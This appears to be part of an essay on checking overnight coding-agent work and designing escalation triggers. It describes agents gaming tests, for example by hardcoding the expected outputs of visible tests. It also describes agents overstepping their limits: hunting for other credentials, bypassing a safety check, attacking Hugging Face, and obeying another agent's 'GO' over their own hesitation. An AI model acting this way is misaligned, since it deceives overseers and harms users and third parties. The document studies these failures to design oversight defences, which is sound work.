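Proofs may become practical for much more software. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the cost of formal proof has fallen by four orders of magnitude. Cook suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent or that an automated financial contract limits its owner's losses, and considers such problems easier than research mathematics. At the online shop, the developer could ask for a proof that no invoice total is negative. She would still need tests, because a proof about code relies on assumptions about the compiler, the database and everything else the code uses. Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, argues that people can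 trust proved code much more if they also have an independent way to confirm that it works.

### Correct results that nobody understands

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a statement against using famous problems as AI benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that a solution is only a "proxy" for the insight mathematicians really want into why something is true.

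A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. A proof check doesn't show whether a proof contains a new idea, and it doesn't make the proof easier to understand. It also doesn't identify the earlier work the proof builds on, and the medallists complain that companies announce results too quickly to give proper credit. Buckmaster called one of the papers "AI slop", even though all three of his results had passed Lean.

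Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. People could study AI proofs collectively in the same way. That reply is convincing only if enough people want to do the work, and the medallists fear that having so many finished answers will discourage them.

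Software has a similar problem, with more immediate consequences. Regehr accepted the 11 repairs to the Claude compiler because the tests passed, without knowing whether the repairs were good in any other sense. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the online shop has to keep its billing code working for years. When the tax law changes, some of the old tests will check for the wrong answer, and someone who understands the code and the law will have to write new ones.

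## When work passes the checks and is still wrong

*Ralph Wiggum Loops*, a developer's account of running coding agents overnight, describes nine hours in which three agents closed 71 requests for fixes and features in a computer game. One feature, a secret code that players could type, broke three times. The code began with digits, and an agent had changed the game to read those digits as a menu choice. The tests still passed because none of them entered the secret code. Each repair only moved the conflict, since no agent had identified that both features read the same input.

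Work can pass its tests and still be wrong because the tests were too weak. A thorough test can also enforce the wrong requirement, and an agent can pass a test without doing the task. Writing more tests fixes only some of these faults.

### Tests that cover each part but not the whole

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much weak tests can hide. They gave agents written specifications for 30 systems, from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature on its own. A hidden set combined the same features in the way real users would, without adding any requirements. The study calls the difference between the two results the reward hacking gap, after the researchers' term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose:

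gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, still had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden test scores. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and these parts couldn't pass information to one another. A customer whose query needed all three would have received an error.

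The problem was worse in larger systems. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but it reached 100 on tasks that needed more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also went badly. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's models would probably do better than those in the study. Most of the gap came from parts that didn't work together or from unusual cases the agent hadn't handled. Deliberate cheating was rare, so the measure's name is harsher than most of what it counts.

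When Zhao and colleagues showed the agent tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work and didn't know it was necessary, but they help much less when the work is too hard for it.

### When the specification or the test is wrong

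Suppose the developer at the online shop tells the agent to calculate tax on the full price, when the law requires tax on the discounted price. The agent does what she asked, and its tests confirm it. Any check based on her instruction repeats her mistake, so only someone who compares the instruction with the law can find it.

Even when an instruction is correct, the tests may not match it. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that companies widely used to compare coding models. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each problem. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

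First, many tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details the task didn't call for, such as a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

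The other reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training, so rising scores reflected memory as well as skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's later release notes.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and three experts had approved each one. Reading a test carefully is evidently not enough to show that it is right.

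OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests accepted incomplete work. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%. The engineers may have caught weak tests that the agents missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard.

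A more demanding way to review a test is to try to pass it with work that is wrong. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this for FrontierCode, its own set of coding tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each task's author played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author also wrote a correct solution that differed from the expected one, to see whether the checks would reject it. Cognition reports that its checks accept wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's do. Task authors spent more than 40 hours on each task, and no developer can spend that long checking one night's work. But the developer at the online shop could spend ten minutes working out how a wrong tax calculation might still pass her tests.

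### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the shop wants to offer free shipping on orders over $50. The agent reads this as $50 or more, writes the code that way, and then writes a test that checks whether an order of exactly $50 ships free. The test passes, and it would pass on every later night, because the code and the test contain the same misreading.

Lu and colleagues check the tests that agents write by running them on the old code, where they should fail because the problem hasn't been fixed yet. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did. It wouldn't expose the shipping mistake, though, because the old code charged for shipping on every order and the agent's test would fail on it as it should.

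Tests from a separate source have a better chance of catching a misread requirement. A second agent could write them from the developer's request without seeing the code. If the first agent misreads 5% of requirements and the second makes the same mistake in 40% of those cases, both the code and the tests will be wrong for 2% of requirements. Two copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake more often than that, especially when the request is ambiguous.

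A person can catch some of these mistakes without reading the code. Suppose a developer wants free shipping only for orders over $50, but the agent's code and tests also give it to orders of exactly $50. If the agent has to list its tests in plain language, the list will include "an order of exactly $50 ships free," and the developer can see within seconds that this isn't what she meant. In the code, the mistake is one extra character in a long diff, >= instead of >.

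### Agents that game the checks

An agent can also pass a check by changing it, for example by deleting a test that keeps failing, or by satisfying it without doing the task. In one of the *SpecBench* runs, an agent that had to build a C compiler stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up instead of compiling the programs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

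How often models do this depends mostly on whether they have an honest way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models tasks in which the tests contradicted the description, so that any pass was a sign of cheating. Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models, and *Section 4a*, an outside summary of its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used tasks that models could usually complete honestly:

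| Source | Model | Tasks | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | Tests contradict the description | 54.0% |
| *Section 4a* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible | 45.0% |
| *Section 4a* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% |
| *Section 4a* | Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible | 37.5% |
| *Section 4a* | Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible, with an instruction not to cheat | 20.0% |
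| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mostly possible | 13.9% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mostly possible | 0% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and models differ, and companies have since released newer models. The rates from impossible tasks are also a poor guide to an ordinary night, when most tasks have a solution. They matter when a test is wrong, because the agent then faces a test it can't honestly pass, as the models in *ImpossibleBench* did. OpenAI's audits suggest that such tests are not unusual. Fixing a bad test therefore removes a reason to cheat as well as a cause of wasted work.

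Newer models don't necessarily solve this problem. Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessors, but Anthropic says in a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in training "becomes harder as models advance".

An instruction not to cheat is easy to add, and it nearly halved the cheating rate for Mythos Preview. But the model still cheated on one impossible task in five, which is far too often for a team to rely on the instruction alone. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, as StrongDM often did, is more dependable. The agent may have its own copy of the tests, but the copy used to decide whether to accept the change should be kept outside the sandbox. Jarmak describes a design that also records the exact version of the work, the check and the environment with each result, so that an agent can't pass the check with one version and submit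 another. FrontierCode also limits which files a change may touch.

None of this would have stopped the false compiler, because the agent didn't alter any tests. Hidden tests exposed it at once. But if an overnight loop reports each hidden-test failure and lets the agent try again, the agent gradually learns what those tests contain. A team can avoid this by saving a few tests for a single final run and leaving any failure for a person to examine.

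### Retrying until something passes

The more bad attempts an agent submits, the more likely it is that at least one will pass the check. Suppose the check catches 90% of bad attempts, independently each time. After five bad attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. After ten it is 65%, and after 22 it is 90%.

In practice some attempts are good, and the agent stops at the first one that passes. Consider a list of 100 tasks. On 90 easy ones, each attempt has a 95% chance of being right. On ten hard ones, it has a 5% chance. The check accepts all good work and misses 10% of bad work. The outcome depends on how many attempts the loop allows:

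| Attempts allowed per task | Changes accepted | Bad changes among them | Tasks left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4 | 1.4 (1.6%) | 12.6 |
| 5 | 95.4 | 4.0 (4.2%) | 4.6 |
| No limit | 100 | 7.0 (7.0%) | 0 |

The check is equally good in every row. Retrying makes the result worse because the easy tasks pass almost immediately, and nearly all the later attempts are on tasks the agent can't do. Removing the limit of five attempts adds 4.6 accepted changes, of which three are bad. To the developer, the run with no limit looks like the best of the three because it finished the whole list.

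The number of attempts therefore helps people decide which changes to read. In this example, a change that passed on the first attempt has a 1.6% chance of being bad, while one that needed more than five attempts has about a 66% chance. A loop that records only the final pass discards this information.

Real attempts aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can give a miss rate that is too high or too low. If an agent submits the same bug five times, the test gives the same result each time, and the chance of a miss stays at 10%. But an agent normally reads the error message and changes whatever the test flagged, which may remove the symptom and leave the fault in place. If this raises the miss rate from 10% on the first attempt to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, the chance that at least one of five bad attempts gets through is 68%.

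A developer watching the run would probably step in after the third or fourth failure, but an unattended loop can keep trying until morning and build later tasks on any bad change it accepts. More time doesn't reliably correct the problem. In *SpecBench*, the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests remained after more rounds of improvement, and the largest gaps often grew.

### Code that works but that its maintainers would refuse

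Some faults don't affect what the program does today. In the overnight run on the computer game, each piece passed its tests, but the developer called the result "a game-shaped pile of features". Two agents had each written the same helper function in different files. Other agents had stored the player's party of characters in two places, and some features read one while the rest read the other. The project's instructions still described a process that had changed 20 tasks earlier.

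METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often the people responsible for a project would reject AI-written changes that pass automated tests. Four maintainers, who decide what their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have refused roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

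Some refusals were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the change didn't solve the problem or broke something else, so the tests had missed real bugs as well as poor quality. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and current models would probably do better. METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. An overnight agent is in a similar position to the agents in the study, because no maintainer will comment on its work before morning.

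FrontierCode provides newer figures, using tasks and criteria written by more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects. Some criteria block a merge, and a change that fails any of these scores zero. The others only affect the score. Tests check most of the behavior, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. In one early task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function, and this was a blocking criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the screen. The output was identical, but if anyone later changed where warnings go, the other lines would still go to the screen.

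Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks than the first version and tests more of what users leave unsaid. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 17.7%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

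The share of changes that clear every blocking criterion is at least as high as the 49.1% score, because those changes can still lose points for smaller faults. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse the other 50.9%. The tasks are also deliberately hard. However, no maintainer reads each change, so the result depends on how well the written criteria capture what maintainers want. Cognition sells a coding agent and runs the test itself. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in a catalog kept by the outside research group Epoch AI, labels the test's previous version "Not enough info".

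A maintainer's approval is a useful standard, but approved code can also be wrong. Cognition based its model solutions on changes that projects had already merged, and in its audits it often found unusual cases that those changes handled badly. In 80% of the tasks, the final solution differs from the merged one. An agent running one of the audits found a security hole in a project's existing code.

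Teams can turn some of this judgment into checks, as Cognition did. An AI model can compare each change with a written list of the project's conventions, and a size limit can stop an agent from rewriting files unrelated to its task. These checks work best on faults that somebody has already thought of. The developer of the game planned to keep a register of which features share which files for agents to consult before making changes, but hadn't yet tested whether they would consult it.

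### What is still worth a person's time

A specification is short, and every change that follows from it can inherit its mistakes. Suppose that finding an error in one takes ten minutes, correcting it before the run takes another ten, and each of the night's 11 changes that depends on it would take 600 minutes to sort out later. By the same reasoning that Lijo applies to sampling, reading the specification is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above

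10 / (11 × 600 − 10) = 0.15%

Few people write instructions that reliably. For a single finished change in which an error took five minutes to find, the threshold was more than five times as high, at 0.85%.

The tests deserve attention for the same reason, especially changes to existing ones. If an agent edits a test so that a $40 order with a $50 voucher may produce a negative invoice, it has changed what the shop accepts, regardless of what else is in the diff. A gate can hold every edit to an existing test until someone has read it. There should be few of these edits on most nights, so reading them takes little time.

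Reading the code is worthwhile where the tests are known to be weak or the agent struggled. In the example with 100 tasks, a developer who read only the changes that needed more than five attempts would read fewer than five and find about three bad ones. If she instead read five changes that passed on the first attempt, she would usually find no bad ones. The number of attempts can therefore help her choose what to read first, but she shouldn't assume the other changes are correct, because about four bad ones would have passed within five attempts.

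Someone also has to check how the parts fit together, which no single diff shows. The game's developer suggests regular human review and tests that play through the whole game. Agents would work alone only on isolated, low-risk code, and people would handle the places where features meet, such as the input that the menu and the secret code both read.

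## When the system should stop and call a person

A developer who leaves an agent running overnight may know exactly where it is likely to go wrong but be asleep when it does. Before she leaves, she can set escalation triggers, which are conditions that make the run pause or stop and call a person. Each call takes someone's time, and people who are called too often pay less attention, so a useful trigger calls only when a person's answer would help enough to justify the interruption.

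### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose that an action is dangerous with probability p and would then cost L dollars. A call to a reviewer costs c, and the reviewer catches a fraction r of dangerous actions. A call prevents an average loss of prL, so it is worth making when prL is greater than c, which means

p > c/(rL)

If each call takes $5 of somebody's time, these are the thresholds that p has to exceed:

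| Loss if the action goes wrong | Reviewer catches 90% of dangers | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.56% | 3.7% |
| $10,000 | 0.06% | 0.37% |
| $200,000 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers blocked. A less attentive reviewer should get fewer calls because each call prevents less harm. An average action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm is worth a call only if the possible loss is $200,000 and the reviewer is careful.

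The rule assumes that the call comes before the action. As Jarmak points out, a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only record what happened. Wrong refusals also raise the cost of a call. If the reviewer refuses 3% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $20 of work, a call costs about $5.60 instead of $5.

If a missed danger would cost $10,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of dangers, calls break even when one in 1,800 concerns a real danger. But no reviewer will keep catching 90% over 1,800 calls, so r, the share of dangers the reviewer catches, can't be a fixed number.

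### When more calls catch less

Suppose that each call lowers the reviewer's chance of catching any later danger by δ, and that the later calls will include D dangers on average. The call then has a hidden cost of δDL, and the rule becomes

p > c/(rL) + δD/r

If δ is 2 percentage points, D is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the threshold for a $10,000 loss rises from 0.06% to about 1.2%. The new term doesn't contain L. If all the dangers are equally costly, higher stakes alone can't justify asking about everything, because each unnecessary call makes the reviewer more likely to miss a danger later.

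Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated a tiring reviewer in June 2026 in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to the reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. After n reviews, the catch rate is

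r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the floor at the 65th review. The best policy in the simulation sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

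No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed decline. The same paper also measured how much reviewers disagreed about risk, but it used AI models playing three kinds of reviewer.

The 64% isn't a guide to an ordinary night either, because Turan chose mostly hard cases. Somebody should have approved or blocked 83 of the 125 actions. When two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, it makes sense to ask about 80 of the 125, even if the reviewer can handle only 25 well.

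Anthropic's testers did much worse than the reviewer in Turan's model. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, already below the level at which Turan's reviewer stops getting worse, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. We can't tell from these two averages, which come from different groups of testers, whether attention holds up for a while and then drops, as Turan assumes, or declines from the start.

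At the measured rates, asking a person less often helps only a little. Suppose that 100 actions need a decision and that a filter puts 90% of the dangerous ones in the riskier half. A reviewer who sees only that half, and catches 17% of the dangerous actions throughout, stops about 15% of the total. A reviewer who sees all 100, and catches 17% in the first 50 and 5% after that, stops 11%. Even a fresh reviewer misses five dangerous actions in six, so a larger improvement requires calls that are easier to judge.

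Some experimental evidence supports calling a person only for selected cases. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which this raised detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The agents in the study misbehaved covertly in an artificial setting, so the gain may be different in everyday software work.

### What each trigger detects

The most direct triggers are actions that are irreversible or go beyond what the user allowed. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, has more than twenty default rules for such actions. Besides destruction and data leaks, the rules cover steps that make later problems harder to notice or stop, such as disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions. In one real incident Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error and began searching files and settings for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed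 a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

These triggers can prevent harm, but only if someone has already stated the limit. They also miss ordinary actions that become irreversible later, such as an edit to the tax code that the shop then uses for its invoices.

Repeated denials suggest that an agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. Auto mode stops a run after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total. At its false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false denials in a row would happen only about once in 16 million sets of three actions. Three in a row is therefore strong evidence of a real conflict, unless the agent keeps repeating one harmless request that the reviewer misjudges. The limit of 20 is less reliable in very long runs. A harmless run of 1,000 actions would get about four false denials, but one of 5,000 would get about 20 and have a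 roughly even chance of being stopped. Neither limit helps if the agent gets a dangerous action approved on its second try.

Limits on money and time stop loops that would otherwise run all night. They are simple to enforce, but they don't measure danger, since an agent can delete a database for a fraction of a cent. The right spending limit also varies widely between users and jobs. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A limit of $1,000 for everybody would stop the heaviest users every day and let a $50 job run to twenty times its expected cost. A multiple of the job's expected cost is a better limit. A time limit should allow for waiting, because an agent may spend hours on a slow build without doing anything wrong.

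An agent that isn't making progress may try something riskier next. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorized message board. Some agents turned to riskier methods as they put more effort into reasoning. A limit on failed attempts would probably have ended many of these runs before the agents attacked another company.

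Progress is hard to measure. The number of failing tests may stay the same for hours while an agent works on a difficult problem, or fall because the agent has gamed a test. A run also needs a clear finish. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days after finding the correct answer, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had solved the task.

Detecting an unusual trajectory takes a monitor that reads the whole run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that works in stages. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing and read the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it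 monitors. The online shop can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity, but it can have a second model read the log. Such a monitor can catch actions nobody thought to forbid, but its errors are the hardest to predict because no exact rule defines an unusual run.

### When the agent asks

An agent can also stop because it isn't sure what to do. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself sorted the reasons:

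| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The model asks more questions on hard tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that the model may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. Only 11% of the stops were requests for approval. An agent that is confident but wrong won't ask, so the system still needs the other triggers.

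Vague requests and missing access account for a quarter of the stops, and a developer can often resolve both before she leaves in the evening. She could have the agent list its open questions and the access it needs along with its plan.

An agent that doubts whether it has permission should stop and wait for a person to answer, whatever other agents say. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

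Anthropic notes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) asked 21 experienced users of coding agents when they wanted the agents to check in. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry (shared by 13 users) was subtle bugs that get through review. The sample is small, and the answers describe work during the day, whereas reaching a milestone is a poor reason to call someone at night.

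Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that scores each proposed action and then either lets it run silently, lets it run but notes it for later inspection, or stops to ask the developer. Noting actions for later is the most useful option overnight, because it shows the developer what to check in the morning without waking her.

Hedwig learns from its user's decisions. A few denials in one part of the code make it ask more often there, and a few approvals have the opposite effect. In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, an AI judge decided that 4 of 11 changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about six changes, including all four. Claude Code, which received the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two changes, both among the four. With a simulated permissive developer, for whom no change needed a check-in, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude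 Code never did.

Learning from approvals is risky when people approve without reading. In the test, Shukla and colleagues treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the typical user would be counted as preferring fewer check-ins even if they approved carelessly. A system that learns this way should give approvals made in a second less weight than denials and faults that surface later.

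### An alert at 3 a.m.

Suppose the agent at the online shop finishes its tax fix at 3 a.m. and tests it on a copy of the next batch of invoices. It finds the wrong tax on 1,200 invoices, which the shop will send at 6 a.m. The agent asks to hold them. The live invoicing system is outside its sandbox, so the request triggers an alert.

The call should go to somebody who can hold the invoices, who may not be the developer who started the run. Jarmak says every alert needs a named owner who can reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let it resume. An owner without those powers would be responsible for work they can't control. The owner also needs to know about earlier alerts. At OpenAI in July, the people leading the response did not know what another team had seen in May.

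Jarmak's own agents may wake a person for suspected wrong decisions and for questions of scope or trust, but not for successful runs or routine technical matters. The message has to name what is at stake, ask a question that the person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system can't decide. For the shop, it might read:

> 1,200 invoices with the wrong tax will go out at 6:00. Do you want to hold them until 9:00? Customers would then get them three hours late, but otherwise the shop must correct them afterwards. The agent recommends holding them but doesn't have permission to do so. It is continuing with unrelated tasks.

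Jarmak has not measured whether this format saves time or prevents mistakes. The recommendation is the most doubtful part of the format, because a tired person may accept it without thinking. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 participants in which making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, while explanations did not. Participants liked the most effective methods least. The shop could hide the recommendation until the person has chosen an answer.

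The message should also link to evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the billing system's list of affected invoices. It should go out early enough for the person to check that evidence, at three rather than at a quarter to six. In a study of pathologists that Jarmak cites, time pressure made the errors from following bad automated advice more severe, though it didn't make people follow such advice more often.

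The system also has to ensure that an answer still applies when it arrives. If the person agrees to hold 1,200 invoices but the batch has grown to 1,900 by then, the system should ask again instead of applying the old approval to all of them. An approval can expire at a set time and apply only to the exact action the person saw.

### What happens if nobody answers

An alert needs a default action in case nobody answers. If each person on the call list has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, calling two people gives a 91% chance that at least one answers, and calling three gives 97%. The real figures will be lower if the same problem, such as a public holiday or a broken paging service, can affect several people at once.

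The safest default is usually the one that is easiest to undo. Late invoices are a nuisance, but the shop can't recall wrong ones, so it should hold them if nobody answers. The agent doesn't need access to the invoicing system for this. In the evening, the developer can give the alerting software permission only to delay the six o'clock batch until nine. If the agent reports a fault in the invoices, the software delays them without waking anyone.

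Claude Code's default response to too many denials depends on how the run started. In an interactive session, it returns to manual approval and waits until the user comes back. If a script started the run, no user is available to approve actions, so Claude Code ends the run.

Pausing keeps the session intact, so a person can inspect it and let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI chose pausing for its long-running model. But work stops during the wait, and the agent may resume with outdated information. Ending the run is better when the agent may be compromised or stuck, since the system can then revoke all its access. But an agent stopped halfway through changing a database may leave the database worse than before, and a fresh agent won't have the reasons for earlier decisions. The system should save the work and the log before it ends a run, and let any step that would be dangerous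 to interrupt either finish or roll back.

An agent that is waiting for a person wastes the least time by continuing on other work. If six tasks remain at 3 a.m. and three of them depend on the blocked one, the agent can finish the other three by morning. That is reasonable if the question concerns a single decision, such as whether to hold invoices. But if the agent has tried to get around a limit, everything it does is in doubt, and it shouldn't continue on any task.

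### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most severe alerts page its safety, security and research teams when monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has also made its rules clearer on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

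Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions by the attacking agents on 11 July, or about 160 every 30 minutes. OpenAI separately aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses a run. Its eventual goal is automatic shutdown in severe cases.

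For a small team, pausing at once is usually better. Suppose an alarm has a probability x of being real. Waiting an hour before pausing then costs an average of xD, where D is the damage a real failure does in that hour. Pausing immediately costs (1 − x)I, where I is the value of the work lost if the alarm is false. An immediate pause is cheaper when

x > I/(I + D)

If an idle agent loses the shop $20 an hour and a real failure would cost $300 an hour, the system should pause whenever the alarm has more than about a 6% chance of being real. Stopping a large training run wastes far more money, which may be why OpenAI gives people time to rule out a false alarm before the run is stopped. But by the same calculation, the system should still pause the run immediately if the possible damage is large enough.

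### How many alerts people can handle

Hospital nurses who hear too many alarms become less sensitive to them and respond less, a condition called alarm fatigue. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research in which each patient set off between 950 and 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour.

Estimates of how many of these alarms are false differ widely. The same research found 15.3%, while *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (2023) gives 72% to 99%. One likely reason is that studies define false alarms differently. For example, a monitor may correctly detect a low oxygen level that returns to normal within seconds and requires no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) reports that about 70% of alarms in adult intensive care add nothing to nurses' work. It also cites 566 alarm-related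 deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, although that number doesn't show how many resulted from fatigue. Similarly, an agent's alert may correctly flag an unusual command that requires no action from the developer.

Adjusting alarms seems to reduce alarm fatigue. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) describes a study in which alarm fatigue and false alarms both fell after nurses received training that included setting alarms for individual patients. The training and the new settings were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects. The review also notes that nurses often keep the default settings, and developers are likely to keep an agent's default triggers too.

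On-call engineers usually get fewer alerts, but each takes longer to investigate. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* says a security analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, which is a vendor's own figure but gives a rough sense of scale. Ten agents that each take 1,000 actions a night would produce about 40 false denials at auto mode's rate of 0.4%. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, these alerts would include at most one real danger on a typical night. Even an analyst who was awake and did nothing else couldn't investigate all of them.

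A sleeping person can tolerate far fewer false alarms. To limit them to one a week across the ten agents, a trigger could be wrong only once in 70,000 actions, a rate about 280 times lower than auto mode's. No single denial is reliable enough to justify a page, so the system has to combine several signs or page only when it detects an actual effect, such as data arriving at an outside address.

If the threshold for calling a person is too high, serious incidents can go unnoticed. In the July attack on Hugging Face, several of the company's security tools produced alerts, but noze reports that these were never rated as severe as they should have been because nothing connected them in time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* cites the company's explanation that the agents' thousands of failed attempts drowned out the one that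 worked. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That helps only if the system rates the signal as severe. The system should therefore combine alerts about the same agent or credential, so that twenty weak signals from one source produce a single urgent message.

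### Triggers for one overnight job

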